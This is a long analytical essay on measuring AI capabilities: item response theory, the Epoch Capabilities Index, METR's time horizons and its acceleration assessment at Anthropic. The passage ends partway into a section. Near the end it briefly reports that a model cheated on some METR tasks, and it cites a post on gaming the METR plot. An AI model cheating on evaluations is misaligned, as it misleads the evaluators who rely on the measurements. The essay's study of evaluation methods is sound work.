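Designing a good evaluation is work that is hard to check, and METR has tested models on it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evidence on how far public models could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review, in one task models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful.

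In the same summary, METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This rating is hard to reconcile with the less favorable result unless the bar was lower than real usefulness to METR. The summary does not define the bar or give the number of designs, so the size of the improvement is unclear. It does suggest that models improved within a year, but that the best of them were still not producing evaluations that METR's staff wanted to use.

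METR also had models score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people. This matters for plans to have models write open-ended tests, because a model would usually have to grade the answers too. According to Newsroom America, Matt Putz, a contributor to the METR post, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to verify.

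## Can many tests be joined into one scale that has no top?

Evaluators who can't get new tests fast enough can combine old ones. A test that is too easy for this year's models may still separate last year's, and some models will have taken both that test and a harder one. The statistical methods schools use to compare students who sat different exams can also place AI models on one scale, even when two models have no test in common.

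### Item response theory

Dynamic Boundary Evaluation used the Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory. A common extension gives each item a second number:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(t − b)))

P is the chance that a model passes an item, t is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The new number, a, is the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates models whose ability is close to its difficulty. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of passing by e^a. That factor is 2.7 in the Rasch model, where a is 1 for every item, and 7.4 if a is 2. If a is close to zero, strong and weak models pass the item about equally often, so it is of little use for measuring ability.

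Item response theory also shows where on the scale a test measures ability most precisely. A commenter on the LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the item information curve, which plots how precisely an item measures ability at each level. The height of the curve is a²P(1 − P), where P is the probability that a model passes the item and a is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. The standard error of an ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the summed heights for all the items. P(1 − P) is 0.25 when a model passes half the time and about 0.01 when it passes 99% of the time, so a test made of easy items needs many of them to measure ability precisely.

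### Joining an easy test to a hard one

Suppose an easy test and a hard test each have 500 items, and the items within each test are equally difficult. Models A and B have taken both.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 4.7% | 1.0 |
| B | 88% | 12% | 2.0 |
| C | 98.9% | 62% | 4.5 |
| D | not taken | 88% | 6.0 |

The scale needs a zero and a unit, so we set the easy test's difficulty to 0 and its discrimination to 1. A model's ability is then the log odds of its score on that test, which are 1.0 for A and 2.0 for B. On the hard test, their log odds are −3.0 and −2.0. The gap between A and B is one unit on both tests, so the hard test also has a discrimination of 1. Both models are four units lower on the hard test, so its difficulty is 4.

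Model C is near the ceiling of the easy test, with only five or six mistakes. This score gives an ability estimate of 4.5 with a standard error of 0.43. The hard test gives the same estimate with a standard error of 0.09, because C passes about 62% of the items. Model D never took the easy test, but its 88% on the hard one gives an estimate of 6.0. The formula predicts that D would make about one mistake on the easy test, so the two models would differ by only about four mistakes there, compared with about 130 on the hard test.

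The link between the tests adds error. Because A and B pass so few of the hard items, the distance of four units has a standard error of about 0.15, even if the discrimination is known. This error carries over to every ability measured through the hard test. Two shared models are also too few to estimate the discrimination well, since the true gap between A and B on the hard test could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.5 units. A good link needs many shared models with a wide spread of abilities.

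### Estimates above the hardest test

The scale has no maximum because the predicted score approaches 100% without reaching it, however high the ability. If C and D also took a third test with a difficulty of 8, the same calculation would extend the scale upward. But until someone provides that test, estimates become less precise as models move past the hardest existing one. For a test of 500 items with a discrimination of 1:

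| Ability minus test difficulty | Expected score | Expected mistakes | Standard error of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 250 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 88% | 60 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 9 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 1 | 0.90 |

A model that makes no mistakes has no finite ability estimate, because a higher ability always fits a perfect score slightly better. An evaluator can conclude only, with 95% confidence, that the model's ability is at least 5.1 units above the test's difficulty.

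Wrong answer keys give the scale a top again. If 2% of a test's keys are wrong, the formula places a model that is always right only 3.9 units above the test's difficulty, however able the model is. The evaluator can lower the maximum accuracy in the formula to account for this, but has to know how many keys are wrong.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) applied the formula to whole benchmarks instead of single items. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, fewer than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, and set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, to zero. They then estimated the abilities, difficulties and slopes (their term for discrimination) that best reproduced the scores.

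They estimated ability without using release dates or training costs, yet the estimates for the best models rose in a roughly straight line over time. The increase was 0.55 units a year (95% range: 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Epoch AI, where most of the authors work, maintains a version of this scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and updates it as new results arrive. People use it to compare models that share few benchmarks and to track progress over periods when single benchmarks saturate. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current calculation, which estimates a range of plausible values for every ability, difficulty and slope together. It then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two values have no uncertainty by definition, and every other model gets a 90% interval for its position relative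 to them.

Two benchmarks with the same difficulty can have very different expected scores if their slopes differ. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model's ECI has to rise by about 35 points for its expected score on WeirdML to go from 20% to 80%, but by only about 13 points on ARC-AGI. At an ECI of 140, ARC-AGI is harder, with an expected score of 25% against 39% on WeirdML. At 150 the order reverses, with 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML.

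Some measurement theorists would regard this reversal as a fault. *AI Measurement Science*, a textbook from Stanford AIMS Lab, contrasts a prescriptive school built on the Rasch model with a descriptive approach that fits more general formulas. The Rasch model gives every item the same slope, so the order of difficulty is the same for all AI models, and the number of correct answers contains all the test's information about ability. Benchmarks were not designed to have equal slopes, so requiring them would mean discarding many benchmarks.

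ECI has no maximum value, as Epoch AI points out, but it depends on a supply of unsaturated tests. A model gets an ECI only if at least four of its benchmark scores, after adjustment for guessing and similar effects, fall between 10% and 90%. A future model that scored above 90% on all but three benchmarks would have no ECI. Perfect scores count as 99.9%, so they can't raise the estimate indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* says benchmarks usually last one to three years, so someone has to keep replacing them.

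The newest benchmarks are the hardest to place on the scale. Few models do well on them at first, so most scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, where they contain little information about difficulty. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of these tests. The scale is therefore least certain at its upper end, where the best models are.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

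An index with no maximum can help show whether AI progress is speeding up, which a saturated benchmark can't. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's version of the index, AECI, for this purpose. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

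Anthropic's index, AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI values are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the index over time, one before a chosen date and one after, and divides the second slope by the first.

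METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimate rose from about 1.7 when METR included recent internal models.

The confidence interval does not cover the choice of method. Under other reasonable methods, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure. The index may have understated the capability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its later growth look faster, or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR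 considered whether Anthropic's own models were overfitted to benchmarks, which would have pushed the estimate up.

Fitting two straight lines can also make a single jump look like a lasting change of pace. Suppose a developer releases a model every month and ability rises by one point each time. In the third month after the chosen date, a much larger model adds six points at once, and then the old pace resumes. If the two lines have to meet at the chosen date, the second one, fitted to twelve months of data, is about 1.7 times as steep as the first. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two* suggested that Anthropic's Mythos model might be a similar case, because training a larger size of model for the first time could produce a one-time gain. The next smaller model, Opus 4.7, had continued the old trend.

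Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit this explanation, but thinks the internal models rule it out. That is plausible, since several strong models in a row are better evidence of a faster trend than one. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* lists as a limitation that its method for detecting acceleration assumes a single break, when a real change of pace may be gradual.

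METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but that it is unclear how well the result applies to more complex work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders must rely more heavily on AECI than METR did.

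The exact ratio matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The public estimate of 1.9 is consistent with this view, but its interval extends well above and below 2.

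### Eighteen kinds of demand

Item response theory estimates an item's difficulty from how a particular group of models performed, so adding new models can change the estimate. A new item has no estimate until some models have tried it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*) avoids both problems by rating what an item requires before any model attempts it.

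The ratings use 18 scales. Eleven describe general abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other minds. Five describe areas of knowledge, from natural science to everyday life. The last two describe how unusual the item is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale runs from 0 to 5+, with a written description and three examples for every level. One of the items is a well-known puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. It may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

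GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks in this way. Five people rated a sample and agreed on a level for each item after discussion. The average rank correlation between their levels and GPT-4o's was 0.86. The researchers then tested 15 language models on all the items. They defined a model's ability on each scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time. For this, they used only items that were rated no higher on any other scale.

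Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 on knowledge of natural science, and its accuracy on the relevant items was 62%. If the researchers had copied each of the hardest items 500 times, its accuracy would have dropped below 40%, but its ability would have stayed at 4.3 because it would still have passed the same proportion of items at each level.

To predict results on new items, the researchers trained a small statistical program for each model. It estimated the model's chance of success from an item's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. They compared it with a version of Llama trained to make the same prediction from the text of the question. The table gives the probability that each method predicted a higher chance of success for a randomly chosen item the model got right than for one it got wrong, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the stronger ones.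 Random predictions would score 0.5.

| New material | Demand ratings | Llama trained on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

Once the items had demand ratings, training the program took four seconds per model, compared with 300 hours for Llama. The program's predicted success rates differed from the actual ones by about one point on familiar tasks and four points on new benchmarks.

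These are good results for a method that doesn't use the question itself as input, but the predictions were weaker where they would be most useful. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model tested, the figure fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. The researchers suspect that the training items didn't cover enough combinations of demands, and that too few were hard enough to challenge the best models.

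The same shortage limits their claim that the scales do not saturate. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* quotes the study's conclusion that the method addresses saturation. This is true in principle, because a rubric can always describe a higher level and old ratings stay valid when someone adds one. But the battery had very few good items at level 5 or above, and the best models still passed many of them, so ability estimates above 5 come from extending a fitted curve. To limit how far that curve extends, the researchers added an artificial point at level 20 where every model fails, and gave it half the total weight. The estimates for the strongest models depend partly on this choice.

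The researchers propose a second rubric for levels 5 to 10+, which would apply only to items already rated 5+. But someone would still have to write or collect those items, and both people and models would need to tell a level 7 problem from a level 9 one.

### Forecasting scores

If ability follows a steady trend, an evaluator could estimate how well future models will do. Developers can already do this over short distances by training small models and extending the curve. Krajewski and colleagues did so with an average error of about 2 points. Outsiders usually can't, because they would have to train the small models themselves.

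In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed observational scaling laws, which use the published scores of about 100 existing models instead. Models from different families need different amounts of computing power to reach the same score, so a single curve from compute to score fits poorly. The researchers found that a few underlying abilities could account for most of the differences in scores. Within each family, these abilities rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, but some families turned compute into ability more efficiently than others. The researchers could therefore predict how well models such as GPT-4 would perform as agents from their results on simpler tests.

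Ho and colleagues dropped the assumption about compute and extended the trend over time. In October 2025, they forecast a rise of about 1.65 units in three years, three times the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. They called the forecast naive and warned that it ignored what was driving the trend. METR's assessment provides an early check because its faster period begins in the same month. If the best models kept improving 1.9 times as fast as before, they would gain those 1.65 units in 19 months instead of 36. At the lower ratio of 1.4, they would take about 26 months. The forecast looks too slow so far, although METR's higher figure covers only one developer and a different version of the index.

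Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier change of pace by comparing how well several curves predicted data left out of the fit. On three of four measures, including ECI, progress had sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. The best predictor used separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. A forecaster who extended the older line would have missed this, because nothing in the earlier scores indicated that a new kind of model was coming.

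Experts' forecasts were not necessarily better. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Predicting a score on a particular benchmark is harder still, because it also requires the benchmark's slope. In July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4. Suppose a forecaster had correctly predicted a gain of 20 ECI points (the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5) by September 2026. The predicted score would be 21% if Tier 4 had WeirdML's slope and 78% if it had ARC-AGI's. GPT-6 Astra actually scored 97.6%, on a corrected version of the test.

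The forecaster couldn't have learned the slope from the early results, because scores of a few percent all lie on the flat part of the curve. Ho and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Owen that found forecasting especially hard before scores on a benchmark reach the steep part. Evaluators therefore have the least warning about new, very hard tests, the kind they most need to plan for.

### One number for uneven abilities

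Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model, but they chose one for simplicity. Their estimates explained, on average, 81% of the variation in actual scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. A single number is a fairly good summary because developers tend to improve many abilities at once.

The exceptions follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to do the opposite on both. A buyer who wants a model to read maps could therefore make a bad choice by picking the one with the higher ECI. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI even if it is very good in its field.

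One remedy is to publish separate indices for different subjects, as Epoch AI does for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as its general index. A model might have an ECI of 160 for mathematics and 155 overall, meaning that it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with an overall ECI of 160. Each subject needs enough unsaturated benchmarks of its own, so dividing the index makes the shortage of hard tests worse.

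Another remedy is to fit several abilities at once. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on LessWrong, fits four skills and includes human test takers. Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, so no single order of difficulty can suit both. *General Scales* uses 18 abilities per model, which do not all improve together. Knowledge depended mostly on the size of the model, while training models to reason step by step improved logic, quantitative reasoning and understanding of other people. Two models with the same average could therefore fail at different things.

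A single index is probably enough to track the overall pace of progress. It is much less useful for deciding whether a model can do a particular job or has developed a particular dangerous ability, because the index can keep rising while one ability stays flat and another jumps.

### What a point on the scale means

An ECI of 150 has no meaning by itself, because the formula fits equally well if every ability and difficulty is doubled and every slope halved, or if every ability and difficulty goes up by 10. Ho and colleagues suggest comparing differences in score with the gap between two familiar models. On their original scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway between them.

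Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Both rises do multiply the odds of passing a given benchmark by the same factor, but whether they matter equally depends on what someone cares about. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. At that rate, a steady gain of 15 points a year would multiply the time horizon by eight every year.

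METR's ratio of 1.9 avoids part of this problem, because doubling the size of every point leaves the ratio unchanged. But errors in the slopes of new benchmarks can still distort it. The number of points a model gains equals the rise in its log odds divided by the slope. If the fit underestimates the slopes of the newest benchmarks by a third, progress on them looks 1.5 times as fast as it is, and steady progress appears to accelerate. Outsiders can't easily check AECI for this error because most of its benchmarks are private.

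The scales in *General Scales* are easier to interpret because each level comes with a description and examples. Ho and colleagues instead tried to translate their index into time horizons. For models they had left out of the fit, the index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while GPQA Diamond scores alone explained 75%.

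## Does measuring tasks by human working time avoid the ceiling?

METR's time horizon measures a model by how long people take to do the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate. In principle this scale has no maximum, and hours of work, unlike points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, mean something outside the test. But someone still has to supply tasks long enough to challenge the best models and work out how long people would take to do them.

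### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first measures how long its tasks take people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful completion times, leaving out failed attempts. If three people take 30 minutes, one hour and two hours, the task counts as one hour long, while the ordinary average would be 70 minutes.

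METR then runs the model about six times on every task, and a program marks each run as a success or a failure. The last step is to fit a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of human time:

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. The formula is close to item response theory, except that task difficulty comes from timing people rather than from the models' results.

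Suppose a model attempts ten tasks at each of four lengths, six times each:

| Human time | Successes in 60 runs | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 53 | 88% | 7.6 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 40 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 20 | 33% | 1 to 2 |
| 16 hours | 7 | 12% | 1 to 7.6 |

The odds fall by a factor of about four when the tasks get four times longer, so β is about 1 and the odds are roughly h/t. The model's time horizon is two hours, where the odds are even, because two hours is midway between one hour and four on a logarithmic scale. The horizon for 80% success, where the odds are 4 to 1, is 30 minutes. Both figures measure how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

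### From two seconds to 27 hours

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks that took people between one second and 30 hours. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. The timing took 2,529 hours of human work. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 had one of 110 minutes in 2025. Horizons had doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). The trend was more certain than any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model's horizon in the same direction.

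When METR recalculated the horizons of 14 models on its enlarged set of 228 tasks in January 2026, the new values generally fell within the old confidence intervals. The November 20, 2026 update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer. Kinniment and colleagues report that horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks now double about every 3.6 months. They also report that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks with checkable answers. This is a little over three eight-hour days, less than the "work week" described in some news coverage.

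Kwa and colleagues projected that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes 2.6 doublings, so at the new rate the horizon would reach 167 hours around September 2027.

The figure of 27 hours is less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the best models should have reached about 46 hours by September. Perhaps 12 hours was too high, or the new tasks are harder for models than old tasks of the same length. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and in March she raised this to over 100 hours on METR's older kind of task. The November figure is much closer to her first prediction, but it comes from different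 tasks, so it doesn't show which forecast was better.

### Estimating times for tasks that nobody has timed

In the 2025 set, researchers estimated the human time for 21 of 169 tasks, or 12%. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) put the share of tasks without valid timings at 29% for the enlarged set, and METR used an expert's value for those tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the human times for the November set are mostly estimates.

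If the estimates of human working time are all too high by the same factor, every horizon is too high by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the doubling time. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months rises from 1 hour to 27 hours in about 17 months. If the estimates are right for one-hour tasks but double the true time for tasks rated at 27 hours, the horizon rose to only 13.5 hours, and the true doubling time is about 4.6 months.

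In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026) independently reran METR's calculation with the uncertainty in human times included and found the trend fairly robust. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some people fail. The analysis did not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look too short and could distort the doubling time as well.

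### A set of tasks still has a longest task

An evaluator can report a horizon longer than any task in the set, but only by extending the fitted curve. Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours each, there are 31 of them, and a model passes about 80%. With β equal to 1, that pass rate, or odds of 4 to 1, gives a horizon of 64 hours. But with only 31 tasks, the pass rate has a margin of error of 14 points, so the horizon could be anywhere from about 31 to 250 hours. More runs on the same tasks would not help much, because most of the uncertainty comes from having so few tasks.

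METR ran into this problem. Its 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the current rate. According to Cotra, the set had only 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and the model completed 14 of them at least some of the time. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

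Longer tasks extend the range, but only for a limited time. A tenfold increase in length covers 3.3 doublings, which is about 12 months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling, or 23 months at the slower rate Kwa and colleagues found in 2025. The table shows what it takes to time people on 30 tasks of each length, with four attempts per task at $100 an hour.

| Length of task | Human hours for the set | Cost of timing | Calendar time for one attempt |
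|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 1,920 | $192,000 | 2 days |
| 160 hours | 19,200 | $1.9 million | 4 weeks |
| 1,600 hours | 192,000 | $19 million | 40 weeks |

These amounts are probably too low. Only 286 of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks in the 2025 study succeeded. At that rate, four attempts would give about two usable times, and failures would probably be more common on harder tasks.

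The ladder of question sets described earlier needed a constant number of new items each time the models' odds doubled. Each tenfold increase in the time horizon also needs a roughly constant number of new tasks, but each task takes ten times as much human work as those in the previous set. A large developer could pay the $19 million but couldn't shorten the 40 weeks, which would use up more than nine of the 12 months that the new tasks were meant to last. Tasks of 16,000 hours would take one person eight years. Evaluators therefore have to estimate completion times for very long tasks, and the experts making the estimates will rarely have seen anyone do one from start to finish.

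The calculation also assumes that every tenfold increase in length is an equal step in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this using 26 AI models' results on the older set of 228 tasks. They fitted a flexible curve from human time to difficulty, which was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so the first few doublings after it probably needed less improvement than later ones. Their curve also predicted held-out results better than METR's, although they do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. If there is another flat stretch among tasks that take weeks, models would outgrow the new tasks sooner than the table assumes.

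### Software tasks and messy work

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the choice of tasks can greatly affect a model's horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had very few tasks in some time ranges. According to the post, Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably failed every task between two and four hours because that range had only six, mostly from cybersecurity contests. A developer could then raise its model's horizon by training on such contests.

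METR's larger sets make this harder, and it has also studied other kinds of work. Its paper *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer, though often with weaker data. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The similar growth across domains is good evidence for the trend, but because the horizons differ so much, a hospital or a law firm can learn very little from a horizon of 27 hours on software tasks.

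The tasks are also unusually tidy. METR says its chart is not a sign that AI may soon replace much of the world's knowledge work, though Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing it as one. METR points out that most jobs involve other people and have goals that a program can't score, and that its human times apply to someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues tested models on METR's internal software fixes, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The models' success rates matched what the contractors' times predicted, but were lower than the staff's times predicted.

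Kwa and colleagues also rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. If that still holds, messiness shortens the horizon by some factor but doesn't slow its growth.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it does slow the growth, based on data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's work. According to Faisal's summary, models could do tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google with 80% success. Naam's estimates for the same models on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times as long.

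Those estimates are extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured by METR, but the gap remains large without them. In 2025, horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%. If that ratio still holds, METR's 27 hours becomes 4.5 to 7 hours at 80% success, which is 17 to 45 times as long as the companies' figures. Much of this difference could come from whose time was measured, if the companies' figures describe staff who know the code well, because METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers.

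It could not explain a growing gap, and Naam finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Four months at one company is weak evidence about a trend, but growth in the real-work horizon is the right thing to measure. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found a gap between test scores and ordinary work. On real tasks from Epoch AI's office, none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it sets for its own employees.

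The November update includes more open-ended work. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization. The models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, although METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Calculating a time horizon requires clear successes and failures on tasks of many lengths, and METR has only a few tasks that call for judgment, so the 27-hour figure does not cover this kind of work. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative evaluations but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

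### Why 50%?

METR uses a 50% success rate mainly because it is the easiest point to measure, though an employer would rarely accept work that is wrong half the time. In the example with a two-hour horizon, the model reaches 99% success only on tasks that take people about 73 seconds or less. METR would need many very short tasks to measure this, and a few broken ones would ruin the result, because even a perfect model would only just reach 99% if 1% of the tasks were impossible.

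METR also replies that the choice of success rate hardly affects the trend. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 204 days at 80% success and 207 days at 50%. METR expects the same at higher levels of reliability, though it hasn't measured this. The difference in horizon length still matters a great deal to someone deciding what to delegate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% one.

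A 50% success rate can also come from very different patterns of failure. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again and picking the best attempt would therefore help with only about a third of these tasks. The results split this way because human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty for AI. *Is there a half-life* notes that models struggle with some spatial puzzles that people solve quickly, and quickly finish other tasks that would take people an extremely long time.

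### Tasks longer than a working week

Cotra questions whether human working time remains a meaningful measure for very long tasks. Debugging one failing test takes about an hour, and splitting it among several people would not help, because each step depends on the last. But a team can divide a month of software work into parts, write down how they fit together, and finish sooner than one person could. Cotra suspects that most projects of many months are collections of tasks that each take a few weeks.

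METR already excludes the most easily divided work from its long tasks, counting 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. If nearly all long projects can be divided as easily, there are almost no true 1,000-hour tasks, and a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to complete projects of any size by splitting them among copies of itself. Its time horizon would then jump from weeks to years with little change in the model.

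Cotra thinks dividing long projects into smaller pieces probably won't fully work, because splitting up a six-month project so precisely that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. A colleague of hers suggests measuring the calendar time a large team would need, since extra people can't shorten the parts that have to happen in order. A project that takes one person a year but a team three weeks would then count as three weeks. This seems a better measure of difficulty, but measuring it would require hiring a team for every attempt.

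### Why measurement is getting harder

Because long tasks are scarce, horizons depend more on choices in the analysis. In a note on its modeling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that fixing a mistake in regularization, a technique that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme, lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the estimated horizon also depended heavily on how METR detected and counted runs in which the model had cheated.

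People also become less useful as a standard once models match or beat them. The time a person takes on a coding task shows roughly how hard it is, but once a model does better than every person tested, there is no higher human score to compare it with. People are still ahead mostly on work that programs can't grade.

METR also has little time to measure a horizon before a release. The measurement takes at least one to two weeks even when the tasks already exist, and developers often give it little more than that. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks to help judge whether it would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. One was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another used a set of rated conceptual arguments. Five difficult tasks can inform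 that judgment, but they are too few to fit a curve from human time to success.

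## Can a test be built with no maximum score?

METR marks each run as a success or a failure, so a model that makes a program twenty times faster can get the same credit as one that barely meets the target. An evaluator could score the speedup itself, which has no obvious maximum. Evaluators have also rated models by their results against each other, given them unsolved problems, and asked professionals to judge their work on real jobs.

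### What pass/fail grading discards

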